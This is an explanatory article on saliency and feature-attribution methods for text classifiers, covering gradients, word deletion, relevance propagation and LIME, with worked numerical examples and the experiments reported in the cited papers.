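# Saliency and feature-attribution methods for text models before 2023

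## Text classifiers and what it means to explain one prediction

Feature-attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring the parts of its input. For a text, the parts are words or pieces of words, and each score is meant to express how much that part contributed to the output. The set of scores for one output on one input is called an attribution. People usually view it as a heat map, with the high-scoring words shaded. Between 2013 and 2022, feature attribution was the standard way to explain a text classifier, a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes.

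Earlier text systems had less need for attribution methods. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes older techniques, such as hand-written rules, decision trees and logistic regression, as inherently explainable. The neural networks that replaced them were often more accurate but much harder to understand. Logistic regression is still the best place to start because attributing its predictions takes no extra work.

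### From words to a score

Text classifiers filter spam, identify the language of a document and flag abusive comments. Work on attribution often uses sentiment analysis, which usually means deciding whether a review is positive or negative. To build a classifier, a developer collects texts that people have labelled with the right class, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to bring its outputs closer to those labels.

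In their textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through a small example with six hand-made features. They assume the weights have already been trained and apply the classifier to a short review that begins with complaints and ends with enthusiasm.

| Feature | Value in the review | Weight | Value × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
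| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

The classifier adds up the last column, plus a constant of 0.1, to get a raw score of 0.83, called the logit. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z) for a logit z, turns this into a probability, here 0.70 that the review is positive. A logit of zero gives exactly 0.5, so the sign of the logit decides the class.

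The last column is already an attribution, and an exact one, since its entries and the constant add up to the logit with nothing left over. The negative words had the largest effect and pulled the score down. The exclamation mark has a fairly large weight but contributed nothing, because the review contains none. (How strongly a model would respond to a feature and how much the feature did in this particular text are different quantities, and it is easy to confuse them.)

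An attribution depends on which output it explains. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so raising the logit from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 0.982 to 0.998. A word that adds 2 to the logit can therefore have a large or negligible effect on the probability, depending on the rest of the review. With more than two classes, the model computes one logit per class, and an attribution has to specify which class's score it divides up.

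Neural networks do not need the hand-made features. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Training gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Embeddings* that a classifier can therefore handle a word missing from its labelled examples if it has learned from words with similar meanings. However, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) found in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* that embeddings learned only from context put "wonderful" close to "amazing" but failed to capture that both are the opposite of "terrible". To capture sentiment, they added a second training objective, which was to predict a review's rating from the embeddings of its words.

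Layers of arithmetic then mix the embeddings, and the final layer computes a weighted sum much like the one in the table. Unlike "number of positive words", however, the quantities it sums have no names. One can still multiply each by its weight, but the products don't explain the prediction to a person. Attribution methods are meant to trace them back to the words.

Most of the experiments use one of two kinds of network. One is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997). It processes a text one token at a time, updating an internal state after each. Learned gates control what enters and leaves that state, so it can retain information from an early word until the end of a long text.

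BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented in *BERT* (2018), processes all the tokens in a text together. It is first trained on books and Wikipedia articles to predict masked words from the words on both sides. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds one output layer, which takes as input the vector of a special marker at the front of the text, and trains the whole network further on labelled examples.

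Both are built from functions that have derivatives, which several attribution methods require. A derivative measures how fast an output changes as one input number changes slightly. The gradient is the list of all such derivatives, one for each input number. Training uses the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights to determine which way to adjust them. To explain a prediction, one can instead hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the logit with respect to the input. In the linear classifier above, that gradient is the column of weights and is the same for every review. In a neural network it depends on the text, because the effect of changing one word depends on the others. The gradient is easy to compute, since most deep-learning software provides it with a single call, as Danilevsky and colleagues point out.

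Turning a gradient into one score per word requires choosing how to combine its components. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers for each token, so a sentence of 20 tokens enters the network as 15,360 numbers, and the gradient has as many components, 768 for each token. Derivatives also fit language poorly, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a writer either uses a word or leaves it out, and a slightly altered embedding generally corresponds to no word.

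### The film-review datasets

Much of the evidence on attribution for text comes from two collections of film reviews. One is SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of sentences from film reviews with human judgements of their sentiment. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included SST-2 in its benchmark of nine language tasks, with about 67,000 training examples and 1,800 test examples. GLUE's training set is so large because it includes phrases from the sentences as separate examples, many of them only a few words long. The benchmark in *Towards Efficient NLP* (2021) uses only complete sentences and has 8,544 training examples. Devlin and colleagues reported 93.5 per cent accuracy on SST-2 for the smaller BERT model and 94.9 per cent for the larger.

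For the IMDB dataset, Maas and colleagues gathered 50,000 whole reviews from the Internet Movie Database, allowing at most 30 per film so that a few popular films would not dominate. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes the reviews as "highly polar", with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Lukewarm reviews, whose labels a reader might well dispute, appear only in a separate unlabelled set.

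In an early result on IMDB, Maas and colleagues classified 87.8 per cent of reviews correctly using only which words each review contained, not their order. Their best system reached 88.9 per cent. A classifier that ignores order cannot distinguish a "not" directly before "good" from a "not" three paragraphs away. Single words evidently carry most of the signal in film reviews, which probably made sentiment an easy test for methods that give each word one score. The test is harder when words change one another's effect.

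### One prediction or the whole model

An attribution is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction on one input. A model-level explanation describes how the model behaves across inputs. The table above contains both, since the weights apply to every review and the products in the last column apply only to this one. Anyone who has a linear model's weights can compute the local explanation for any text. A neural network has no comparable column of weights to read, and you can't tell from an attribution for one review what the model will do with the next.

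Local explanations dominated the research. Of the 50 papers that Danilevsky and colleagues classified, 46 explained individual predictions and 4 explained the model's predictive process as a whole; 29 of the 50 worked by scoring features. The ratio somewhat overstates their prevalence, because the survey was about explanations that justify predictions to an end user and explicitly set aside work on understanding a model's behaviour in general.

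*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reported on the first BlackboxNLP workshop, a 2018 meeting about the inner workings of neural language models, and found both "prediction interpretability" and "model interpretability" among the contributions. One method could also provide both. Gupta and Schütze, for instance, found the phrases that drove a network's individual decisions, then pooled them by class to show which patterns typically led the network to each answer. With enough local explanations and a sensible way to combine them, a person can therefore build a model-level explanation.

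The distinction matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Alignment diagnosis means finding out whether a model has tendencies or aims that nobody intended. This is a question about the whole model, so a heat map over one sentence is at most one piece of evidence.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even for a single prediction, a heat map can look right and be wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative, and the heat map highlights "awful". Most readers would find that convincing, because "awful" is a sensible reason to call a review negative. But the classifier may have responded to the title of a film that everyone in the training data hated, in which case the heat map misrepresents how the model made its prediction.

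In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its prediction. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and who believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached its result. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences.

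They therefore argue that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the highlighted words with those that human annotators consider important does not test faithfulness either, because it measures agreement with what the model should have used rather than what it did use.

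An explanation can help people do their work without accurately describing how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the heat map highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the scores were arbitrary. The case is artificial, but the same applies to any explanation whose appearance happens to correlate with the model's accuracy.

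They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the two differ. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This seems right, but they offer no such measure themselves and leave the difficult work of developing one to the field.

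Jacovi and Goldberg identify several assumptions behind existing tests, and the one they call the linearity assumption matters particularly for heat maps. It holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They do not necessarily endorse it. The assumption is exactly true of the six-feature classifier, but two ordinary English words are enough to make it fail.

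### Two words, one score

In this example, a sentiment model receives the phrase "not good" as input, and positive logits mean positive sentiment. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar.

| Words present | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| "not" alone | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "good" alone | +2 | 0.88 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | 0.18 |

It is realistic for "not" to count as slightly negative by itself. Text systems often discard very common words, but Maas and colleagues kept negating words in their vocabulary because negations are themselves evidence of sentiment.

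If the two words contributed independently, "not good" would score −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and the model would call it positive. The actual score is 3 lower. To write this as a formula, let a and b be dials that run from 0 to 1, with a for the presence of "not" and b for the presence of "good". Then

F(a,b) = −0.5a + 2b − 3ab

gives all four scores in the table. Only the settings where each dial is at 0 or 1 correspond to actual texts. Half a "not" is nothing anyone could write, and a real network might behave differently in between, but F is the simplest function that fits.

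The last term, −3ab, is the interaction. It is zero when either word is absent, and when both are present it is larger than both of the other terms, so it determines the outcome. The designer of an old-fashioned classifier could handle it by adding a feature for the pair, "contains 'not good'", with a weight of −3. The pair would then have a row in a table like the first one. An attribution with one score per word has no row for the pair, so the −3 must be assigned to "not", which reversed the meaning, to "good", which would otherwise have counted as praise, or to both in some proportion.

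How much of the −1.5 each word should get depends on what one wants a contribution to mean. Better access to the model will not help, because F is already known completely. The main attribution methods define contribution differently and give different answers for this phrase, and not all of them require the two scores to add up to −1.5.

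## Gradients and word deletion, 2013–2016

Gradient saliency, an attribution computed from the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input, came to text from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score for an object class. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Near any one image, a linear model whose weights are the derivatives of the score at that image approximates a deep network. Their saliency map shows the magnitudes of these derivatives, all computed in one backward pass through the network, the same computation that supplies gradients during training.

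"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used saliency maps to locate objects. Although its network was trained only on labels for what each picture contained, boxes drawn around the salient regions had an error rate of 46.4 per cent in a 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained on object locations. The paper also describes a model-level method, which adjusts an artificial image until the score for a class is high. The resulting image shows the class as the network has learned it. Early work on text mostly adopted the saliency map.

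### From pixels to words

In *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) used saliency to summarise IMDB film reviews. Their network computed a vector for each sentence before classifying the review, so they could take derivatives with respect to sentences as well as words. They ranked the sentences and kept the top few.

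To check such extracts, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, trained a separate, simpler classifier on full reviews. Its accuracy was 83.0 per cent on full reviews, 81.7 per cent on only the two top-ranked sentences of each review, 74.5 per cent on two random sentences, and 68.6 per cent on the first and last sentences. The extracts clearly preserved the sentiment, but the results are weaker evidence that the network itself had relied on those sentences, because any strongly opinionated sentence would have helped the second classifier.

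Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, wanted to know how networks combine the meanings of words. They wrote the score of class c as a function of the word embeddings e and approximated it to first order:

S_c(e) ≈ w(e)·e + b, where w(e) = ∂S_c/∂e

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and b is a constant. The saliency of each embedding number is the absolute value of its entry in w(e). They compared three networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: an LSTM; a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions; and a plain recurrent network, which reads token by token like an LSTM but has no gates. For "I hate the movie", "hate" had high saliency in all three networks, and the other words had almost none in the bidirectional LSTM.

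The method worked less well on their third sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the plain recurrent network, only the words of the second clause had high saliency. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone. It must therefore have used the first clause, whose words had low scores, so a reader who saw only the heatmap would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Li and colleagues called this a limitation of the method and suggested that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases.

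The paper also has heatmaps of negation and intensification, but these show the values in the network's internal vectors for a phrase, not gradients. Intensifiers such as "a lot" and "incredibly" strengthened the values in a few dimensions. The effect of negation was less clear, although it consistently reversed some dimensions. In a separate plot of which phrases had similar vectors, "not good" lay among the negative words, as expected, but so did "not bad". The researchers took this to mean that the network had not learned one fixed transformation for "not". Their evidence about words that change each other's effect therefore came mainly from the internal vectors, while the gradient heatmaps mostly covered sentences whose sentiment was clear from the word "hate" alone.

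### Reducing a vector to one number

A token's gradient has one component for each dimension of its embedding, whereas the gradient for a pixel in a grey-scale image is a single number. Li and colleagues plotted all 60 dimensions of each word in their sentiment heatmaps. But most users want one score per word, so *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) treats choosing how to combine the dimensions as a separate step.

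There are four common schemes. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 0.5, 2) and the gradient of the class score with respect to that embedding is (3, −4, 0).

| Reduction | Calculation | Score | Can it be negative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 norm: sum of absolute values | 3 + 4 + 0 | 7 | No |
| L2 norm: square root of the sum of squares | √(9 + 16 + 0) | 5 | No |
| Mean | (3 − 4 + 0) / 3 | −0.33 | Yes |
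| Dot product with the embedding (gradient times input) | 3×1 − 4×0.5 + 0×2 | 1 | Yes |

The mean and the dot product both keep a sign, but here their signs differ. The mean reflects the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same small amount, and there is no particular reason for that to correspond to anything about the word. The dot product reflects the effect of scaling the whole embedding up or down, which is at least a little like having more or less of the word. Denil and colleagues arrived at the dot product differently, by taking the derivative with respect to a 0-or-1 indicator of which dictionary word stands in each position. They then took its absolute value, which removed the sign.

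In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output, from saliency, which is how much the word actually affected the output. By these definitions, the plain gradient measures sensitivity, and gradient times input measures saliency. For the six-feature linear classifier, the plain gradient gives the column of weights, and gradient times input gives the last column of the table.

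Researchers did not settle on one way to reduce a word's gradient vector to a single score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) traces the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the mean to different earlier papers. Each can be applied to the gradient of either the logit or the probability, so the paper counts six variants of the plain gradient alone, which it tests on planted telltale words. (In a two-class model with a single logit, switching to the probability multiplies all of a text's word scores by the same factor, so it should not affect their ranking.) *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists the sum in place of the mean. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, square and add the components even for gradient times input, which leaves no negative scores. Two papers that report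 "gradient" results may therefore have computed rather different scores.

Without its sign, a gradient score doesn't show whether a word supports a class or counts against it. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) used squared gradients to look for words supporting the class "very negative" in a set of film-review sentences. "Thrilling" and "must-see" sometimes had comparatively high scores. When they ranked words across all 2,210 test sentences for the class "very positive", the top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". Those words probably did affect the "very positive" score, but by lowering it.

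Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) give a similar example in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. The mean, L1, L2 and gradient-times-input scores all highlighted the word "questionable", but of the four, only gradient times input showed a negative contribution.

### Deleting words

Another way to score a word is to subtract the model's output on the text without the word from its output on the full text. This method, called erasure, occlusion or deletion, needs no derivatives and gives a signed score. Bastings and Filippova describe one version that replaces the word's embedding with zeros and another that removes the word entirely, shortening the text. Scoring every word in a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, whereas a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass.

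Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) developed the idea of word deletion in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They criticised the derivative method, which Li and Jurafsky had used a year earlier, for relying on the "overly strong assumption" that the score is a linear combination of the input features. They instead measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it) when they removed a word. Averaging this change over all the test sentences that contain the word gave its overall importance to a model. "Masterpiece" was the most important word for both kinds of LSTM, and the plain recurrent network was much less sensitive to the loss of most sentiment words.

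The most useful results were the negative scores, which belong to words whose removal improves the prediction. Among the largest were those for "revelatory" in a negative sentence that called a film flat "but with a revelatory performance", and for "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this". From a list of such cases, Li and colleagues identified several recurring reasons for the model's mistakes, including sentiment words that only describe the plot, words whose meaning the context reverses, and praise inside a concession.

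Deleting one word at a time cannot show what a group of words does together, so "Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure" (Li et al., 2016) also looks for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Because trying every combination would take far too long on a real text, Li et al. trained a second model to choose the deletions. They rewarded it for changing the label, with a larger reward for removing fewer words. On hotel reviews, it tended to pick phrases about the aspect that the classifier was rating, such as the rooms or the service.

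Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network without using derivatives or deletions. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its value, until the whole score has reached the embeddings. A word's relevance is the sum of the shares that reach its embedding. It can be positive or negative, and the relevances of all the words add up to the class score. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, first applied the method to text, using a network that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. Deleting the words with the highest relevance reduced accuracy faster than deleting those with the largest squared gradients. LSTMs needed an extra rule because their gates multiply signals together. Arras and colleagues gave the gate no relevance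 and passed everything to the signal it controls. In their heatmaps for the class "very negative", "not" and "n't" had positive relevance before words such as "good" and "funny", but negative relevance before "horrible" and "waste".

### "Not good" again

In the invented example, the logit for "not good" was F(a,b) = −0.5a + 2b − 3ab, where a and b are 1 when "not" and "good" are present. Turning a dial from 1 down to 0 plays the role of shrinking that word's embedding to zero. The derivative with respect to the dial, times the dial's value of 1, is then the gradient-times-input score:

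- "not": −0.5 − 3b = −3.5
- "good": 2 − 3a = −1.0

Deletion gives the same scores. Without "not" the logit is 2, so the score of "not" is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. Without "good" it is −0.5, so the score of "good" is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0. The two methods agree because F is a straight line in each dial when the other is fixed, so its slope equals the whole change from 0 to 1. In a real network F is generally curved, so gradient times input only estimates the deletion score.

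The scores sum to −4.5, but the logit is −1.5. The difference is the interaction of −3, which both methods count twice because removing either word eliminates it. Li and colleagues' first-order formula corrects for this double counting with a constant. At this phrase, the approximation is −3.5a − 1.0b + 3, where the constant +3 belongs to neither word and brings the total back to −1.5.

The score of −1.0 for "good" correctly describes the word's effect in this phrase, because adding "good" when "not" is already there lowers the logit from −0.5 to −1.5. The two words' scores are not shares of the −1.5, though many people would naturally read a heat map that way. Relevance propagation avoids the double counting because it only divides up the score it starts with. Taking absolute values would give scores of 3.5 and 1.0, which would not show whether either word counted for or against the film.

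### When the gradient is zero

Gradients can also miss a contribution entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. But if x had been 0, the output would have been 0 instead of 1, so x accounts for the whole output. This is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues credit Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, with reporting it earlier. Both groups' remedies compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information".

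Deletion handles this example correctly, since f(2) − f(0) = 1. It fails when either of two words is enough to produce the same output. Suppose "awful" and "dreadful" each add 1 to x, for a total of 2. Deleting either one leaves x at 1 and the output at 1, so both words get a score of zero, even though deleting both would drop the output to 0. A long review that repeats the same complaint could easily produce this pattern. Searching for the smallest set of words that changes the prediction would find the pair, but would take much more computation.

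### What the pictures were for

Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to locate objects, and Denil and colleagues used them to produce summaries. For both purposes, a map was useful if it picked out the right region or sentence, even if it did not fully explain the network's reasoning. The other researchers were more interested in understanding the models. Li and colleagues hoped in 2015 that visualisation would eventually support error analysis, which became an explicit aim of the erasure paper. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), Arras, Horn and colleagues listed the most relevant words for each topic and compared a neural network with a simpler classifier of similar accuracy to see which model's decisions were easier to explain. Bastings and Filippova concluded in 2020 that the intended user of such explanations was usually a model developer, even when the papers did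 not say so.

Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, used this kind of analysis to improve an older classifier with hand-made features. They trained a neural network to judge whether requests on Wikipedia were polite, then looked for cues that the older classifier lacked. By grouping the requests that most strongly activated each unit, they found two: indefinite pronouns such as "somebody", and punctuation such as "???". A gradient heatmap also showed a fairly strong effect for "somebody". They added both cues to the older classifier and removed its existing pronoun features, which had weaker activations and saliency. Its accuracy rose from 82.6 to 83.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for the network.

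## LIME, 2016

Gradients and single-word deletion can mislead when a word's effect depends on the words around it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed deleting many words at a time, in thousands of random combinations, and fitting a simple linear model to the results. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works even on classifiers that have no derivatives. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

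### How LIME scores words

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the released code does with a text:

1. It picks a random number between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, then deletes that many words at random. If a word occurs several times, every occurrence goes. By default the code makes 5,000 such texts.
2. It runs the classifier on each of them and records the probability of the class in question.
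3. It gives each text a weight, which is larger the more of the original words remain.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present. The coefficients of this model are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier, G is a family of simple models, and g is one member of it. The term L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear models they use the weighted squared error,

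L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is a text with deletions and z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which words it kept. Ω is infinite if g uses more than K words and zero otherwise, which simply caps the length of the explanation. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so they choose K words with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those K words by least squares.

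The weight, or kernel, is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

For text, D is the cosine distance, which here equals 1 minus the square root of the share of distinct words that remain. With the code's default setting, which corresponds to σ² = 0.125, a text that has lost a tenth of its distinct words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. The code draws the number of deletions uniformly at random, so the average sample lacks about half the original's distinct words, and the neighborhood that LIME treats as local is rather large.

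### "Not good" with different weights

The invented sentiment model for "not good" shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that each deletion halves a text's weight, and that all four combinations of the two words enter the fit once. (LIME normally fits probabilities; logits keep the numbers comparable with the earlier ones.)

| Text | Weight | Model's logit | Linear fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
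| "not good" | 1 | −1.5 | −1.17 |
| "not" | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.17 |
| "good" | 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Empty | 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 |

The best linear model has a constant of 1.33, a coefficient of −2.5 for "not" and a coefficient of 0 for "good". Each coefficient is a weighted average of the word's effect on the logit with and without the other word. Adding "good" lowers the logit by 1 when "not" is present and raises it by 2 when "not" is absent. The texts with "not" carry twice the weight of the texts without it, so the average is (2 × −1 + 1 × 2) / 3 = 0. Adding "not" lowers the logit by 3.5 when "good" is present and by 0.5 when "good" is absent, so the same calculation gives (2 × −3.5 + 1 × −0.5) / 3 = −2.5.

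A heat map would leave "good" blank, although the word changes the output in every context. The fit accounts for 76 per cent of the weighted variation in the logit, and the interaction between the words accounts for the other 24 per cent. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggested estimating the quality of the fit from the samples and showing it to the user.

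The answer also moves with the kernel:

| Each deletion multiplies the weight by | "not" | "good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly 0 | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | +0.5 |

With a very narrow kernel, LIME gives the same scores as deleting one word at a time. With equal weights, "good" gets a positive score and the scores add up to −1.5. For two words, these equal-weight scores are the Shapley values on which SHAP is based. None of the rows is a mistake; they differ because they average over different sets of texts, and nothing about the phrase determines which set is right.

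Averaging over many word combinations helps when words are redundant. When either "awful" or "dreadful" was enough for the prediction by itself, single-word deletion gave both a score of zero. LIME with halving weights gives each a score of one third, because some of its samples lack the other word.

Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar advantage when they tested LIME on book and DVD reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average. A procedure that greedily removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. These classifiers were far simpler than neural networks. Later tests used planted shortcuts to check LIME in the same way on neural models.

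### Trust in a model

"Why Should I Trust You?" distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably after deployment. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that explaining one prediction is not enough to justify trust in the model. They thought accuracy on held-out data was also insufficient, because that data often shares the training data's peculiarities.

"Why Should I Trust You?" used the example of a support vector machine that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's explanation consisted largely of words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Even after the headers were removed, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters.

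One explanation revealed the fault in this case, but a developer can't count on opening the right post. SP-LIME, the second method in the paper, chooses which explained examples to show to a person who has time for only B of them. It first runs LIME on every text in a collection and puts the size of word j's coefficient in text i into a table W. The importance of a word is then

I_j = √( Σ_i |W_ij| )

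so a word that matters in many texts counts for more. SP-LIME looks for the B texts whose explanations together cover the greatest total importance, counting each word once however often it appears. After it has picked a post explained by "Posting" and "Host", another post with the same explanation adds nothing, and it moves on to something different. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so the algorithm adds one text at a time, always the one that adds most. Because the gains from extra texts only ever shrink (the "submodular" property that gives SP-LIME its initials, for "submodular pick"), this shortcut achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

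In a simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers with nearly equal validation accuracy, but one classifier in each pair relied more on artificial features that were useless on the test data. A simulated user that distrusted those features picked the better classifier more often with LIME explanations selected by SP-LIME than with randomly selected ones, especially when it saw only a few.

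SP-LIME, introduced in the same paper as LIME, is thus a model-level method built from local explanations. Because W contains only absolute values, the method cannot distinguish a word that counts as praise in half the reviews and as criticism in the other half from one whose effect is consistent. Once the set includes a review containing the word, adding a review where it has the opposite effect does not increase the word's contribution to the score. The method also requires a lot of computation because it must explain every text, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) identifies as a major difficulty. With default settings, the 25,000 test reviews in IMDB would require 125 million runs of the classifier.

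Few researchers took this approach with text. Madsen and colleagues found that most methods for combining local explanations applied only to tabular data, because explanations of different texts are harder to compare. A more recent method, *ExplainReduce* (2025), reduces a large set of local models to a few representative ones. On a table of census records, it matched or beat SP-LIME at predicting the original model's outputs on new cases.

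### The newsgroup experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism to test the newsgroup classifier outside its own dataset. They trained a second version after manually removing many of the words that would not generalise.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
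| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Test accuracy favoured the worse classifier, which was barely better than guessing on the new pages. Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six posts with six highlighted words per classifier, and each combination of explanation method and selection method had 100 workers. According to Madsen and colleagues, 89 per cent of the workers shown LIME explanations chose the cleaned classifier when SP-LIME had selected the posts, and 75 per cent did when the selection was random.

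Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how many workers would have chosen correctly from the posts alone. Ribeiro and colleagues did cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems.

In another experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explained posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. A third round turned the resulting 50 classifiers into 250. Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, rose over the rounds, and it rose more when the posts were selected with SP-LIME than at random. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Over a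 sequence of three rounds, the workers removed about 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random selection. At least half the workers had selected 174 of the 200, so they largely agreed on which words were irrelevant.

### The husky and wolf study

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

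Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed ten predictions from a classifier that labelled pictures as wolves or huskies to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the regions that contributed to each prediction, and answered again.

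| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

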